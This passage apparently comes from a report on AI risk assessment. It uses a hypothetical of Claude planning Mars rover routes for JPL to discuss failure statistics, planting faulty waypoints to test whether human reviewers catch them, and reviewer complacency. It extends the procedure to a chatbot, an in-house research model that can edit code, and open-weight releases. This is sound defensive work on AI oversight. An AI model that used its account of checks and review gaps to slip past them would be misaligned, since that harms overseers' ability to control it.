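Now suppose that one dangerous route in ten crosses soft sand that looks firm from orbit, and that neither the simulation nor AutoNav can detect it. Only the engineers could stop these routes, and this shared blind spot would raise the overall chance of losing the rover almost 11-fold, to about 1 in 9,200. These figures are invented. The ground-level photographs would be especially valuable here because they would give the engineers information that Claude did not have.

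The two successful drives are encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. If the true failure rate were 78%, two drives in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time. JPL would need about 3,000 drives in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 fails. It could get better evidence sooner by having Claude plan routes over ground that earlier rovers had crossed. Engineers could also plant dangerous waypoints in some plans to test the simulation and the reviewers.

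JPL would have to repeat some of this work as it relied more on Claude. The engineers expect Claude to halve the time they spend planning routes. They may save most of that time by drawing fewer waypoints by hand, but they could save some of it by looking less closely at the terrain. For step 6, JPL would therefore need to record how long engineers spent on each route and how many planted mistakes they caught.

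### How the procedure handles the other cases

The combined procedure would be short for the braking classifier. It needs little protection as a model, so nearly all the work would be assessing its role, including tests on pedestrians in the dark and in bad weather. The procedure could also be quick for an airline's maintenance-note drafter if engineers really checked its drafts. Using a frontier model would not by itself raise the drafter's level, although the airline might have to restrict its access more carefully.

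Step 3 needs an additional rule for the chatbot, requiring its developer to estimate the total number of people harmed as well as the worst harm to any one person. A regulator could then set a limit for each, after public debate about how to compare them. Only the developer would have data on most conversations, so outside reviewers would need enough access to check its estimates.

One company would carry out the first five steps for the research model. It knows the model and the system well but also gains the most from a low level. Independent review would therefore matter more here than for the rover, where JPL has its own reasons to doubt a supplier's claims. The reviewers would need to see which code the model can change, who checks that code and whether those checks catch planted faults. They would also need permission to report an unfavourable result.

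Only part of the procedure would apply to a model with downloadable weights. The developer could test the model and decide whether to publish it, but couldn't make every user complete the other steps. A responsible company could still analyse its own system, but a weapon maker would not. The developer would therefore have to make the release decision without counting on isolation or human review, and it couldn't recall the copies if it decided wrongly.
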